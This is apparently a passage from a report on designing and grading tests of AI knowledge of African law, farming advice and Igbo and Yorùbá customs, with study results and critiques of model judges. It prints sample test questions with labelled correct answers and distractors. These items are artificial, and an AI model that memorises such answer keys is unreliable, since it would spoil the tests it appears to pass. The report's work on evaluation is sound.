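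The Court asked for evidence of what Tsonga custom required. Traditional leaders, people in polygamous marriages and academic experts gave accounts that differed in places. The majority concluded that a husband had to tell his first wife about his plan to marry again. It then relied on the constitutional rights to equality and dignity to develop Tsonga customary law to require her consent for a second marriage to be valid. The consent requirement applies only to marriages after the judgment of 30 May 2013, but Ngwenyama's earlier marriage was still invalid because Moyana had not told Mayelane about it. Other judges agreed with the result but saw no need to develop the custom.

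So the answer is yes for a Tsonga marriage after that date. The judgment doesn't directly settle what Zulu or Xhosa custom requires. A fair question has to name the community and the date:

*A couple in Limpopo married under Tsonga customary law in 2005. In June 2020, the husband married a second wife under the same law. What did the second marriage need from the first wife to be valid?*

| Option | Type |
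|---|---|
| Her consent to the marriage | Correct |
| A divorce, because a man can have only one wife at a time | Western default |
| The approval of her family's elders, who decide such matters in African tradition | Pan-African generalisation |
| Nothing, provided that her husband told her about it beforehand | Outdated rule |

The same case could supply another outdated option. The High Court annulled the second marriage because Moyana had no court-approved contract about property. The Supreme Court of Appeal rejected that reason in 2012, but older commentary may still repeat it.

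A model could choose the correct option just because consent sounds fair. Two variations of the question help detect this. If the 2005 marriage had been a civil one, the husband would have needed a divorce before marrying again, so the Western option would be correct. If the second marriage had taken place in 2008, the option about telling the first wife would best fit the majority's view, though an open question would be fairer because the judges differed about the earlier custom. A model that answers "her consent" to all three versions probably doesn't know the law.

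### Invented cases in African courts

In *Mavundla v MEC* (2025), lawyers gave the High Court in KwaZulu-Natal a list of authorities that included cases invented by AI. The judge suspected that the lawyers had relied on AI research without checking it, according to DW. The court referred the matter to the Legal Practice Council, which regulates South African lawyers, TechCentral reports. *The Importance of Ethical and Responsible AI Training in Law Schools* (Stopforth, 2025) cites the case as a reason to teach law students how to use AI.

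Broughton's *Don't rely on bots, magistrate warns* describes an earlier case with a milder outcome, *Parker v Forsyth* (2023). A woman tried to sue the body corporate of her housing complex, and her lawyers relied on cases from ChatGPT that did not exist. The magistrate found no intention to mislead. A lawyer interviewed by DW knew of three such cases in South Africa.

By the end of October 2025, Zimbabwe's Supreme Court had also rejected AI-generated submissions with fictitious cases. Singh and Ncube list Zimbabwe, South Africa, the United States and the United Kingdom as countries where judges have spotted AI in court documents.

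AI has helped some litigants too. In 2023, the Western Cape High Court praised the quality of AI-generated submissions from a man without a lawyer, according to Thaldar.

The rulings show that invented cases waste courts' time and expose lawyers to discipline, but not that models invent African cases more often than cases from elsewhere. Nobody knows how many court documents lawyers write with AI, or how many invented cases go unnoticed. If lawyers in each of two countries filed 10,000 such documents a year and 1 per cent contained an invented case, each country would have 100 documents with invented cases. A court system that checked one document in 20 would find about five of them, while one that checked half would find about 50, although the models made errors at the same rate in both countries.

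Invented laws are the easiest errors to prove, but they were rare in both tests. In *Place Matters*, 0.5 per cent of the answers cited a law that didn't exist, and in the Colombian test 1.6 per cent of the citations were to such laws. Most of the other errors involved real laws, so a judge who only checked that each law existed would miss them. These findings may not hold for case law, because both tests dealt mainly with written laws.

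### Finding the law in force

A test writer needs the current text of a law, which can be hard to get. Kane, Allaya and colleagues (2025), in *An Senegalese Legal Texts Structuration Using LLM-augmented Knowledge Graph*, extracted 7,967 articles from 20 Senegalese legal documents. They had no access to court judgments and had trouble finding recent updates. The latest revisions they list are from 1981 for the Water Code and 1999 for the Family Code. They tested how well GPT-4o and other models extracted links between laws from text they were given, so the scores don't show what the models knew about Senegalese law.

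Laws.Africa's *Legal Knowledge Platform* offers African legislation and judgments in a form that software can search. Its terms depend on how much a user needs:

| Plan | Price in rand | Coverage | Searches or other calls per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Free | One country | 100 |
| Build | From 4,200 a month | One country | 1,000 |
| Scale | From 6,700 a month per country | Several countries | 10,000 |

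The Build and Scale prices cover one collection, such as a country's legislation or its judgments. Downloading a country's full legislation costs at least 42,000 rand a month, billed annually, or 504,000 rand a year. Larger users can negotiate their own terms.

The free plan is enough to check a small test. A researcher who made three searches for each of 300 questions would finish in nine days. But the searchable collections contain only the latest version of each law. To confirm that an outdated option was once correct, a test writer needs the earlier versions and the dates of amendments and repeals, which come with the full download.

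Researchers can also generate questions automatically from collections of judgments, but the text may give away the answers. *Multi-Legal-Bench* (Ovcharov, 2026) shows this problem with European court records. One task was to identify what kind of document a Dutch court had issued. A simple keyword search got 96 per cent right, because the answer usually appeared in the text. When Ovcharov hid the words that gave the answer, one model's accuracy fell from 100 to 52 per cent. A question meant to test a model's stored knowledge of a Kenyan judgment should describe the dispute in new words and leave out the judgment's text.

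Even a complete legal database would leave out customs that no one had written down. To learn those, a test writer has to ask the people who live by them, as the Constitutional Court did in *Mayelane*.

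## Testing farming advice

A fertiliser dose that suits one Ghanaian farm can be wrong for the farm next door, whereas Ghana's intestacy law sets the same inheritance shares in every district. A good test question about farming therefore has to describe a particular farm, and graders have to judge both whether the answer is true and whether the farmer could use it.

### Why advice doesn't travel

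In *让非洲小农户用上中国大模型，现实吗？* (钱, 2026), a Chinese news report, Stewart Collis of the Gates Foundation says general models often do badly on practical questions from farmers with small plots. His explanation is that most farming text on the web comes from large farms. He gave no test results, and his foundation supports specialised farming models, but the explanation is plausible. American maize often yields over 10 tonnes per hectare, which allAfrica's *AI Offers Promise for Agriculture, but Smallholder Farmers Risk Being Left Behind* (2026) attributes to machinery, improved seed and irrigation. Advice written for such farms may be useless to someone with a hoe and no irrigation.

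*Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory* (Singh, Ganesh and colleagues, 2026) reports that basic principles such as nutrient ratios apply across India and Africa, but advice on pests, approved pesticides and planting calendars needs local experts. The Alliance of Bioversity International and CIAT, a research organisation, built a model of maize yields in which rainfall, soil, and the amounts of nitrogen and phosphorus were among the strongest influences.

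| Detail of the farm | How it can change the advice |
|---|---|
| Intercropping | 2,4-D, a common weedkiller for maize, also kills beans growing between the rows |
| Variety or breed | A slow-maturing maize variety can fail where the rains are short |
| Rainfall | The right planting date depends on when the rains start |
| Soil | A field short of phosphorus may respond poorly to extra nitrogen |
| Pests | Rice has different pests in western Kenya and eastern India |
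| Registration and supply | A pesticide on sale in one country may be banned in the next |
| Money | A correct treatment is no help if the farmer can't afford it |

*An Agronomist in Every Pocket* (Pethe, 2026) illustrates the last row with a Kenyan farmer whose app correctly identifies fall armyworm, a caterpillar that attacks maize, but recommends a spray she can't afford.

### What agronomists thought of the answers

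The Gates Foundation paid for five teams to build AI advice services for smallholders in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar, under a project called the Agricultural Information Exchange Platform (AIEP). One of the services, Farmer.Chat from the non-profit Digital Green, has answered more than 1.5 million questions in India, Kenya, Ethiopia and Nigeria. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2026) describes the project and its test set, the Golden Q&A.

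Agronomists in Kenya and India chose some of the questions, and others came from 28,896 questions that users had sent to the services. The agronomists also wrote the reference answers. The final set has 114 questions in English, and the project keeps it private. Agronomists then rated several models' answers on factual correctness, completeness, relevance, ease of understanding and whether a farmer could act on them. They rated all the models very highly, with no statistically significant differences between them.

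This is encouraging evidence about general farming knowledge but weaker evidence about Kenya, partly because the set mixes questions from two countries. Collis and colleagues also found it hard to write difficult questions with only one right answer, because the answer usually depended on details such as the previous crop, the fertiliser already in the soil and what the farmer could afford. Questions that can be answered without those details test the parts of farming that vary least.

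The project also compared the agronomists' ratings with automatic scores, several of which count the words that an answer shares with the reference. One of these is Jaccard similarity:

similarity = words in both texts / different words in the two texts combined

"Spray in the evening" and "Apply it after sunset" give the same advice, but their word-overlap score is 0 because they have no words in common. "Spray at 0.5 ml per litre" and "Spray at 5 ml per litre" score 0.71 because they share five of their seven distinct words, although the second dose is ten times the first.

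A model judge's ratings were generally close to the agronomists', and it was the only automatic method with at least low to medium correlations on more than one criterion. Collis and colleagues conclude that a model judge can stand in for experts when only a broad assessment is needed. That may work for averages, but it is a poor way to find bad answers. If agronomists gave 95 answers a 5 and five dangerous answers a 1, a judge that gave every answer 4.8 would match their average and miss all five dangerous ones. The problem may be worse when answers depend on local knowledge, as with the judge that gave explanations of Igbo custom far higher marks than a linguist did.

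### Vague advice and single facts

Singh and colleagues, who work for Digital Green, contrast "apply fertilizer appropriately" with an instruction to apply 120 kg of urea per hectare, 21 and 45 days after transplanting. The first is correct but too vague for a farmer to use. The second is much better, but a farmer could read it as 120 kg each time. Elsewhere in the paper, 120 kg is the total for both doses, so that farmer would use twice as much as intended.

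Their method for catching vague answers checks one fact at a time:

1. Experts correct a model's answer to a real farmer's question, and the corrected version becomes the reference answer.
2. A language model splits the reference into single facts, such as "apply the first dose at 21 days".
3. It splits the tested model's answer in the same way.
4. It matches the two lists by meaning. "Three weeks after transplanting" matches 21 days, but "apply urea after transplanting" matches nothing because it has no dose or date.
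5. It looks for contradictions, such as a different dose or "do" instead of "do not".

*Recall* is the share of reference facts that the answer includes, and *precision* is the share of the answer's facts that appear in the reference. Suppose the reference says to apply 120 kg in total, split it into two doses, apply them on days 21 and 45, and make sure the soil is moist. That is five facts. A model answers that the farmer should apply 120 kg, split it into two doses and weed first. Two of its three facts match:

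recall = 2/5 = 40 per cent

precision = 2/3 = 67 per cent

F1, which the Colombian law test also used, combines the two and is 50 per cent here.

All the training and test data in the experiments come from Bihar, so the results say nothing direct about African farming. Singh and colleagues tested ten models as they were, and tuned versions of three of them. These are some of the results:

| Model | Recall | Precision | F1 |
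|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 13.4% | 94.2% | 23.5% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 26.2% | 64.3% | 37.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42.1% | 56.2% | 48.2% |
| GPT-4o Mini, tuned on expert-checked answers | 50.3% | 53.3% | 51.8% |
| GPT-4o, tuned on a larger mixed set | 58.7% | 54.9% | 56.7% |

Llama 3 8B had the highest precision because it gave very few facts. A test that measured only precision would have ranked it first, even though it left out 87 per cent of what the experts wanted farmers to know.

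Tuning nearly doubled GPT-4o Mini's recall, and four agronomists preferred the tuned model's answers in 203 of 308 comparisons. It is less clear how much the model learned, because the training taught it to list facts in the style of the references, and tuned models gave about 40 per cent more facts per answer. Singh and colleagues suggest that some of the improvement came from knowledge the model already had. More data didn't always help. When they tuned GPT-4o Mini on 62,000 examples that mixed expert-checked and synthetic material, its F1 fell to 33 per cent, below the untuned model's. With 130,000 mixed examples, it rose to 52.7 per cent.

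The study's specificity score looks for features such as quantities, dates and places without checking them against a reference. In one of the study's examples, an answer recommends 5 ml of the insecticide imidacloprid per litre of water, when the correct dose is 0.5 ml. The wrong dose is as specific as the right one, so only the separate contradiction check would catch it. On 200 pesticide questions, that check found about six contradictions from untuned models and about three from tuned models with an extra step that rewrote the facts as friendly advice. These numbers are too small to show that tuning made the advice safer.

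### Nigerian cattle

In May 2026, a veterinary student in Nigeria posted the first draft of a livestock test in *Benchmarking LLMs on African Livestock Knowledge* (fatika, 2026). Its 420 questions cover traditional animal medicine, local breeds, disease recognition, production systems, feed and regulation. They draw on Nigerian veterinary teaching materials, published research and field practice. An answer gets 2 points if fully correct in context, 1 if partly correct and 0 if wrong or misleading.

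The draft reports results for only one model, Llama 3.1 8B, which got 43 per cent of the questions fully right. The model did worst on figures for particular breeds, such as milk yield and body weight, and on traditional ways of recognising and treating disease. It called the White Fulani a beef breed, although Nigerians keep these cattle for both milk and meat. When asked how a Fulani herder recognises trypanosomiasis, a disease spread by tsetse flies, it listed clinical signs from Western veterinary medicine. The reference answer was a rough coat, watering eyes and a particular change in gait.

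The second mistake looks like a Western default, but a vet might also notice a rough coat and watering eyes. The grader therefore needs to decide in advance which signs earn credit. The draft describes no second grader or independent review of the reference answers. It has no matching questions about European cattle, so a small model's limited knowledge of livestock in general could explain much of the 43 per cent. fatika planned to test Claude Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro next. Asking the same models for the milk yields of a Holstein and a White Fulani would be a simple way to measure how much general livestock knowledge affects the results.

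### Checking advice against Ghana's pesticide rules

*Pezego-HITL* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in Ghana that checks pest advice against official rules before a farmer receives it. The system uses the farmer's report to search a pesticide database, then drafts advice and checks the product's registration, the dose and the crop's growth stage. An extension officer, a government adviser to farmers, then approves or edits the draft.

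The researchers tested the system and four simpler ones on 1,240 simulated pest reports. An answer complied only if it satisfied every rule. The table shows the share of compliant answers for the small model GPT-5.4 nano and an open model with 9 billion parameters.

| System | GPT-5.4 nano | Open model |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 62% | 44% |
| Document search | 71% | 53% |
| Pesticide database | 83% | 68% |
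| Automatic criticism and rewriting | 89% | 79% |
| Pezego-HITL | 94% | 86% |

Of these results, the first row comes closest to measuring what the models learned in training about Ghanaian pesticide rules. Relying only on training, the better model broke at least one rule in 38 per cent of cases. The full system would still have broken at least one rule in about 74 of the 1,240 cases.

Li and colleagues used a larger model, GPT-5.5 Pro, to judge compliance. They compared its judgements with officers' decisions on 135 other reports from training workshops. The officers accepted the advice in 116 reports and made substantial changes to 19. The model correctly flagged 16 of those 19 and wrongly flagged two of the accepted reports. It was therefore right on 130 of the 135, or 96 per cent, although the paper gives 91.9. Accuracy isn't very informative here, because approving every report would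 have matched the officers' decisions 86 per cent of the time.

The drafts often had the right general idea but lacked details a Ghanaian farmer would need in a shop or a field. The officers changed the pesticide or dose in 16 of the 19 reports they edited, for example by adding a local brand name or the number of millilitres per knapsack sprayer. Nine reports needed better safety instructions, and nine needed advice on checking the field or controlling pests without chemicals.

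To save time, the system reuses advice that an officer approved for an earlier case. It did this for 59.6 per cent of the simulated reports. The crop, pest and growth stage must match exactly, and the location and description of the damage must be similar enough. But the system does not check what else is growing in the field or how much the farmer can spend, so advice approved for one farmer could be wrong for the next.

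### Grading one answer four ways

This invented question includes the details that a grader needs:

*I farm half an acre in Embu, Kenya. Caterpillars are eating my knee-high maize. Cowpeas grow between the rows, and my family eats the leaves every week. I have a 15-litre sprayer but little money. What should I do?*

Suppose a local shop sells a pesticide that Kenya has approved for both crops. The label says to mix 10 ml with 15 litres of water and wait 14 days before eating anything from the field. A good answer would tell the farmer to check plants in several parts of the field and crush the caterpillars by hand if there are few. If there are many, it would give the product and dose, recommend gloves, and tell the family to stop picking cowpea leaves for 14 days. An answer that covered only maize could easily leave out that last warning, because the maize harvest is still months away.

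Graders score each answer from 0 to 5 on four questions. Is the advice correct? Can this farmer buy what it recommends, afford it and use it on this field? Are the instructions exact? What could happen if the farmer followed them exactly? On the last question, 5 means harm is unlikely and 0 means following the advice could poison someone or destroy the crop. Digital Green's reviewers already consider affordability, local supplies and labour when they check Farmer.Chat's answers, according to Rural 21.

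| Answer | Correctness | Local fit | Specificity | Safety | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Monitor the crop and use a suitable pesticide" | 5 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2.0 |
| An American product, with a dose for a tractor sprayer | 4 | 0 | 5 | 3 | 3.0 |
| The good answer, but with 100 ml instead of 10 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 3.5 |
| The good answer | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5.0 |

The answer with the tenfold dose has the second-highest average score, and it would pass a test with a pass mark of 3. The problem gets worse when a researcher averages over many questions. A model that gave 95 good answers and five with the tenfold dose would score 4.93, while a model that made no mistakes would score 5.

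It is safer to fail any answer with a safety score of 0 or 1, whatever its other scores, and to report the share of dangerous answers separately. Pezego-HITL's compliance rate works similarly, because one broken rule fails the whole answer.

Dangerous answers may be rare, so a small test can miss them completely. If a model gives none in n questions, the highest rate that is still plausible, at 95 per cent confidence, is roughly

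3 / n

If a model gives no dangerous answers to a set of 114 questions, like the Golden Q&A, its true rate of dangerous answers could still be as high as 2.6 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. At that rate, a service that answered 1.5 million questions would give about 39,000 dangerous answers. Ruling out a rate above one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 questions without a single dangerous answer.

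### From answers to harvests

No finished trial appears to have measured whether AI advice raises yields or incomes in Africa. Collis forecast that it could raise productivity by 15 per cent and income by up to 25 per cent. Most of the 36 Ghanaian farmers in a Pezego-HITL survey thought the system had saved most of their crops, but the survey had no comparison group.

A survey of more than 800 AIEP users found high satisfaction, but 30 per cent of them had some higher education, so the group wasn't typical of smallholders. Half of those who hadn't followed the advice blamed a lack of money or supplies. Better advice would help these farmers only if it included something they could afford.

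The evidence is better for older digital services, such as text messages, videos and recorded calls. Devex's *Customized digital advice can help farmers adapt and thrive* counts more than 15 randomised trials of them across eight countries. A meta-analysis found that such services improved yields overall, although some had little effect. But the organisers of these services could check each message before sending it, whereas a chatbot writes a new answer every time.

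Three large randomised trials in Africa plan to measure yields or productivity:

| Place | Villages | What the trial compares | End date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nakuru County, Kenya | 600 | Farmer.Chat, a motivational video, both or neither | March 2027 |
| Oromia, Ethiopia | 317 | Farmer.Chat for extension officers, for officers and farmers, or for neither | January 2028 |
| Northern Nigeria | 240 | Chatbot advice with and without information about risk | December 2027 |

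The Kenyan trial, registered in *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI* (Abate, 2025), mainly measures farmers' use of advice, their knowledge and practices, and their ability to make decisions. Productivity and income are secondary outcomes. According to *Leveraging the Transformational Potential of AI to Empower Small-Scale Farmers in Ethiopia* (Abate and colleagues, 2026), the Ethiopian trial can reliably detect a rise in farm revenue of about 21 per cent or more, so a worthwhile increase of 15 per cent could easily be mistaken for chance. In the Nigerian trial, every farmer gets a chatbot, so *AI Advisory, Risk Communication, and Investment under Uncertainty* (Chamberlin, Gebrekidan and Oyinbo, 2026) can show which kind of advice works better, but not whether a chatbot is better than none.

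These trials could also show which errors matter most if agronomists graded the advice each farmer received. The survey firm 60 Decibels has done part of this for Farmer.Chat by comparing what farmers said they did with the service's record of its answers. Adding agronomists' grades and measured harvests would show whether farmers who got vague or poorly adapted answers grew less.

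## Testing knowledge of customs and norms

Customs often have no written authority to check answers against, so CAB-Igbo, the Igbo test that Uzor and colleagues published in October 2026, relies on native speakers for its reference answers. Its 296 questions cover food, festivals, family, proverbs, etiquette and funerals. One question is why a family may bury a child without mourning rites. Explaining this requires knowledge of the *ogbanje*, a child believed to die and be born again repeatedly.

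The researchers asked each question twice, once with four answer options and once with none, so the test also shows how well a multiple-choice score measures knowledge.

### A proverb asked two ways

The proverb about sharing, "E kechaa n'obi eke na mkpuke", shows how the two formats differ. With options, the question looks roughly like the example below, where the Western default paraphrases the test's own and the other two wrong options are invented.

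| What does the proverb teach about sharing? | Type |
|---|---|
| Divide by extended family first, then by nuclear family | Correct |
| Give each person an equal portion, whatever their place in the family | Western default |
| Everything belongs to the village, because Africans share all they have | Pan-African generalisation |
| Sharing brings people together | Shallow description |

A model could answer this question correctly without having learned the proverb. It only needs to have learned that Igbo families value kinship and that the correct answer to a question about a custom is usually the most specific option.

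Without answer options, the model has to supply the order of sharing on its own. An Igbo linguist scored the written answers for cultural accuracy, giving 2 to answers that were completely accurate and specific to the culture, 1 to those that were partly accurate or superficial, and 0 to those that were wrong, invented or blank. "Families should share what they have" would probably earn 1, and "hard work brings rewards" would earn 0.

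### Choosing and explaining

The linguist graded answers to 59 of the questions. Each model answered them in English, in Igbo with English instructions, and entirely in Igbo, for a total of 177 answers per model. GPT-4o mini chose the correct option 87.0 per cent of the time but gave a fully correct explanation only 2.3 per cent of the time. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the figures were 97.2 and 26.0 per cent. No other model explained more than 4.5 per cent of its answers correctly.

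If GPT-4o mini had guessed blindly whenever it didn't know the answer, its score of 87 per cent would mean that it knew 83 per cent of the answers. It clearly knew fewer, even allowing for the extra difficulty of explaining an answer, so the multiple-choice options must have helped it a lot.

In this table, the multiple-choice scores cover all 296 questions. The other scores are averages for the 59 graded questions in all three language conditions.

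| Model | Right option, English | Right option, all in Igbo | Accuracy of explanations, out of 2 | Language quality, out of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 99.2% | 98.1% | 0.53 | 1.99 |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.2% | 91.1% | 0.06 | 2.00 |
| AfriqueQwen 14B | 99.5% | 74.4% | 0.10 | 1.74 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 96.4% | 86.6% | 0.07 | 1.94 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.0% | 46.1% | 0.06 | 1.93 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.3% | 51.5% | 0.03 | 0.80 |
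| Llama 3 8B Lite | 96.8% | 64.8% | 0.01 | 0.69 |

The eighth model, GPT-OSS 20B, is missing because 60.5 per cent of its multiple-choice responses were empty. Its reasoning had used up the permitted length before it answered.

AfriqueQwen, a model built for African languages, had the best English multiple-choice score but explained the customs hardly better than the others. The English scores are too close to perfect to separate good models from bad ones. They also leave too few errors for the labelled distractors to show whether a model prefers Western defaults to Pan-African generalisations. At its error rate, GPT-4o mini would get only about five of the 296 questions wrong. Even with more errors, a researcher would have to allow for the mix of distractors, because a third are Western defaults and a model that chose wrong options at random would pick a Western default in a third of its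 errors.

An easy way to catch weak distractors is to show a model the four options without the question. If it chooses correctly much more than 25 per cent of the time, the wording of the options reveals the answer.

### The same gap in English

Six of the eight models explained the customs about as badly when asked in English as when asked in Igbo, with no statistically significant difference in accuracy. The linguist judged only 4 per cent of the English answers correct, so most models had almost no room to do worse in Igbo.

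Switching from English to Igbo mainly made the models' writing worse. In English, the linguist labelled 17 of the 472 answers as breakdowns. When both the instructions and the question were in Igbo, the number rose to 158, and 124 answers had problems with repetition. One 167-word answer was almost entirely one word repeated. Some of the models did need better Igbo, but they couldn't explain the customs in English either, so someone who tested them only in Igbo might wrongly conclude that better Igbo was all they needed.

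Gemini was the exception, with accuracy rising from 0.24 out of 2 in English to 0.58 with an Igbo question and 0.78 entirely in Igbo. The first increase is statistically significant, though each average is based on only 59 answers. One possible reason for the improvement is that proverbs are easier to recognise in their original words than in translation. Gemini may also have learned some customs from Igbo text that it could not reproduce in English, since facts transfer poorly between languages. *NaijaFacts* found no such benefit for official statistics.

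### How much one linguist can show

These results depend on one linguist, who seems to have been strict. Gemini's average of 0.53 over 177 answers comes to 94 points. Its 46 fully correct answers, at 2 points each, account for 92 of those, so the linguist gave Gemini a score of 1 only twice. Probably more than two of its answers were partly right, but the instructions told graders to give the lower score when unsure, which may explain why there were so few 1s. A more generous grader would probably raise the averages, though perhaps not the share of fully correct answers.

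The linguist also scored each answer for depth, and that score always matched the accuracy score. Uzor and colleagues reasonably argue that a wrong answer can't be rich, but a brief, accurate answer should still score higher for accuracy than for depth.

A fourth scale, which rates how well an answer suits the context, also adds little. GPT-4o mini's context score of 1.023 equals half its average language score (1.00) plus its share of fully correct answers (0.023). The same sum nearly matches Gemini's context score. The four scales therefore seem to measure only whether an answer is right and whether it is fluent.

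The low accuracy is probably real, because grading the answers more or less strictly is unlikely to raise 2.3 per cent to anything near 87. It is less clear how far the result applies to current models, since the best of these older models did far better than the rest.

### Why the model judge failed

Uzor and colleagues also had Gemini 2.0 Flash grade 1,238 answers from the other seven models, then compared its scores with the linguist's. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

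kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The weighted version used here counts a two-point difference more heavily than a one-point difference.

| Scale | Weighted kappa | Identical scores | Linguist's average | Gemini's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cultural accuracy | 0.112 | 59.8% | 0.05 | 0.57 |
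| Depth | 0.100 | 59.9% | 0.05 | 0.51 |
| Language quality | 0.833 | 90.9% | 1.49 | 1.58 |
| Suits the context | 0.261 | 22.1% | 0.77 | 1.56 |

Gemini graded cultural accuracy badly by all of these measures. It agreed with the linguist only 59.8 per cent of the time, and its average score was about ten times the linguist's. A low kappa alone would not show that its grading was bad, because kappa can be low even when two graders almost always agree. The linguist's average for accuracy implies that at least 94 per cent of these answers scored 0, so a judge that gave every answer 0 would agree with the linguist at least 94 per cent of the time and still have a kappa of 0.

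The likely reason is that a judge can assess grammar from the answer alone but needs other information to check whether a custom is described correctly. Gemini would need the real meaning of a proverb to recognise an invented one, and it explained only 26 per cent of the customs correctly itself. A judge would be more likely to assess customs accurately if it received the reference answer, the points that earn credit and some common mistakes.

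The context scores had a different problem. Gemini ranked the answers in nearly the same order as the linguist (rank correlation 0.883), but its scores averaged 0.79 points higher. A researcher who checked only the correlation would think Gemini was a reliable judge. Its scores might be good enough for comparing models, but not for measuring how well any one of them performs.

Model judges can also disagree with each other. Tan and colleagues had eight models judge whether GPT-4o's answers to 100 everyday English questions favoured any culture. GLM4 rated 99 per cent of the answers free of bias, compared with 73 per cent for GPT-5, 30 per cent for DeepSeek-R1 and 10 per cent for Llama 70B. The average across all eight was 47.6 per cent, but averaging such different ratings doesn't make the result more accurate. Tan and colleagues also took a majority vote among judges with different cultural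 personas, and it rated 69 per cent of the answers free of bias. Ties counted as "no bias", which would tend to raise that figure.

Some disagreement is understandable over whether an answer favours a culture, because that question is vaguer than whether an answer explains a proverb correctly. For both kinds of question, local experts should grade a sample before anyone relies on a model judge, and the sample should include enough correct answers to test whether the judge marks them as correct.

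### Telling a model to be Igbo

A *persona prompt* is an instruction to a model to answer as a particular kind of person. Uzor and colleagues wrote prompts for five personas (a teenage boy, a married woman, a married man, a widow and a professor) in each of two Igbo states, Imo and Ebonyi. They instructed the model to draw on Igbo life in the persona's state and not to give general Nigerian or African answers.

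The table shows multiple-choice accuracy over the three language conditions, first with no persona and then averaged over all ten.

| Model | No persona | With a persona | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.8% | 70.2% | +10.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 91.7% | 93.3% | +1.6 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 89.6% | 89.9% | +0.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 98.2% | 98.3% | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.5% | 78.6% | −2.9 |
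| AfriqueQwen 14B | 93.2% | 87.7% | −5.5 |

Only Llama 3.1 8B improved much. Uzor and colleagues suggest that the persona made it answer more carefully, which fits the finding that every persona helped it. A persona can indicate which people a question is about, but it adds no facts about their customs. These questions already named the Igbo or quoted their proverbs, so a persona could add little.

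Scores for Imo and Ebonyi differed by at most 0.6 points, and Uzor and colleagues infer that the models treat the two state names as labels without meaning. They also acknowledge that the test may be unable to show a difference, because the correct option is the same for both states. Testing whether a model can tell the states apart would require questions that people in Imo and Ebonyi answer differently. The researchers didn't try personas with the open questions, where the models had far more room to improve.

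Personas may not help much with questions of opinion either. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Hu and Collier that details such as age, sex and education explain less than 10 per cent of the variation in most subjective language tasks. If a person's background explains so little of their opinions, a model given only that background can't predict those opinions well. It could still exaggerate the differences between groups.

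### Obligations and taboos in Yorùbá

Breaking a taboo can give much deeper offence than getting a festival dish wrong, so *AfriNORM*, published by Gali and colleagues in November 2026, tests whether language models know what people must, may and must not do. The pilot has 65 questions about Yorùbá norms, in English and Yorùbá.

In one question, Ade is sitting in a chair when an elder enters the room without greeting him. What should Ade do? The correct answer is to greet the elder at once, because a junior always greets first. The *common-sense option* is that he may wait, since the person who enters usually greets those already seated. The *cultural distractor*, which mixes related norms with invented details, is that he must not speak until the elder acknowledges him. Local experts wrote the questions, and the researchers produced the common-sense options by removing the cultural details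 and asking a mainstream model such as ChatGPT.

Gali and colleagues report two error scores, which adapt the Cultural Bias Score to a model's final choices:

Universal Commonsense Bias Score = common-sense choices / all answers

Distractor Bias Score = distractor choices / all answers

| Model | Language | Correct | Common sense | Distractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | English | 98.46% | 0.00% | 1.54% |
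| GPT-5 | Yorùbá | 89.23% | 1.54% | 9.23% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | English | 95.38% | 3.08% | 1.54% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Yorùbá | 89.23% | 3.08% | 7.69% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | English | 85.94% | 9.23% | 4.69% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Yorùbá | 52.31% | 9.23% | 38.46% |

GPT-5 made one mistake in English and seven in Yorùbá. In five of the six extra mistakes, it chose a distractor, so it mostly misidentified which norm was Yorùbá rather than defaulting to general common sense. But six extra mistakes is a small number. If language made no difference, a change at least this large would occur by chance between 3 and 7 per cent of the time, depending on whether the question GPT-5 missed in English was also one of the seven it missed in Yorùbá.

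Llama scored 52 per cent in Yorùbá on 65 questions with three options each. Blind guessing would average 33 per cent and rarely score above 45 per cent. Gali and colleagues describe Llama's score as barely above random chance, which would be true if the questions had two options.

Llama's score may still reflect very little knowledge of Yorùbá norms. It chose the common-sense option only six times. In the other 59 answers, it was right 34 times (58 per cent) and chose the distractor 25 times. With so few answers, that split is hard to distinguish from chance. Llama could have reached its score by rejecting the option that sounded least Yorùbá and guessing between the other two.

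The format encourages this strategy, because the common-sense option is always wrong and the prompt says that the scenario is Yorùbá. The low common-sense scores therefore don't show how models behave when nobody names the culture. The test should also include some questions whose general answer is also right locally, and some prompts that leave out the word "Yorùbá" and give only clues, such as names and places.

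The reasons Llama gave also suggest that it was often matching words. One question asks how a man should greet his wife when he comes home and finds her sitting. In English, Llama chose "E ku ijoko", a greeting that refers to sitting, but translated it as "Welcome, I have returned". In Yorùbá, it chose a phrase that it translated as "welcome back, my love", although the husband was the one who had just come back.

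### Landmarks and practices

Claude Opus 5 scored 96 per cent on culture in the 54-country extension of *NaijaFacts*. This is compatible with the poor Igbo explanations, because the score reflects well-known facts such as landmarks. Thousands of documents may repeat a landmark's name, but very few explain how a family interprets a broken kola nut.

The extension also has only about 13 culture questions per country, enough to cover Nigeria's best-known landmarks and festivals but not the customs of its many peoples. Afolabi and colleagues warn that a test built only from such prominent facts would make models wrongly appear to know Africa well.

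Model quality may also explain part of the difference. Claude Opus 5 is much newer than any model in the Igbo test, and nobody has published its score on the Igbo open questions. If it explained 60 per cent of them correctly, the older models' weakness would account for much of the difference, whereas a score of 10 per cent would mean that the type of question mattered more. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on questions about pictures of African life fell by 40 points when it had no answer options, which suggests that format matters even when the model and the questions stay the same. Anyone publishing a score should therefore state whether the model had options to choose from.

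### Descriptions that distort

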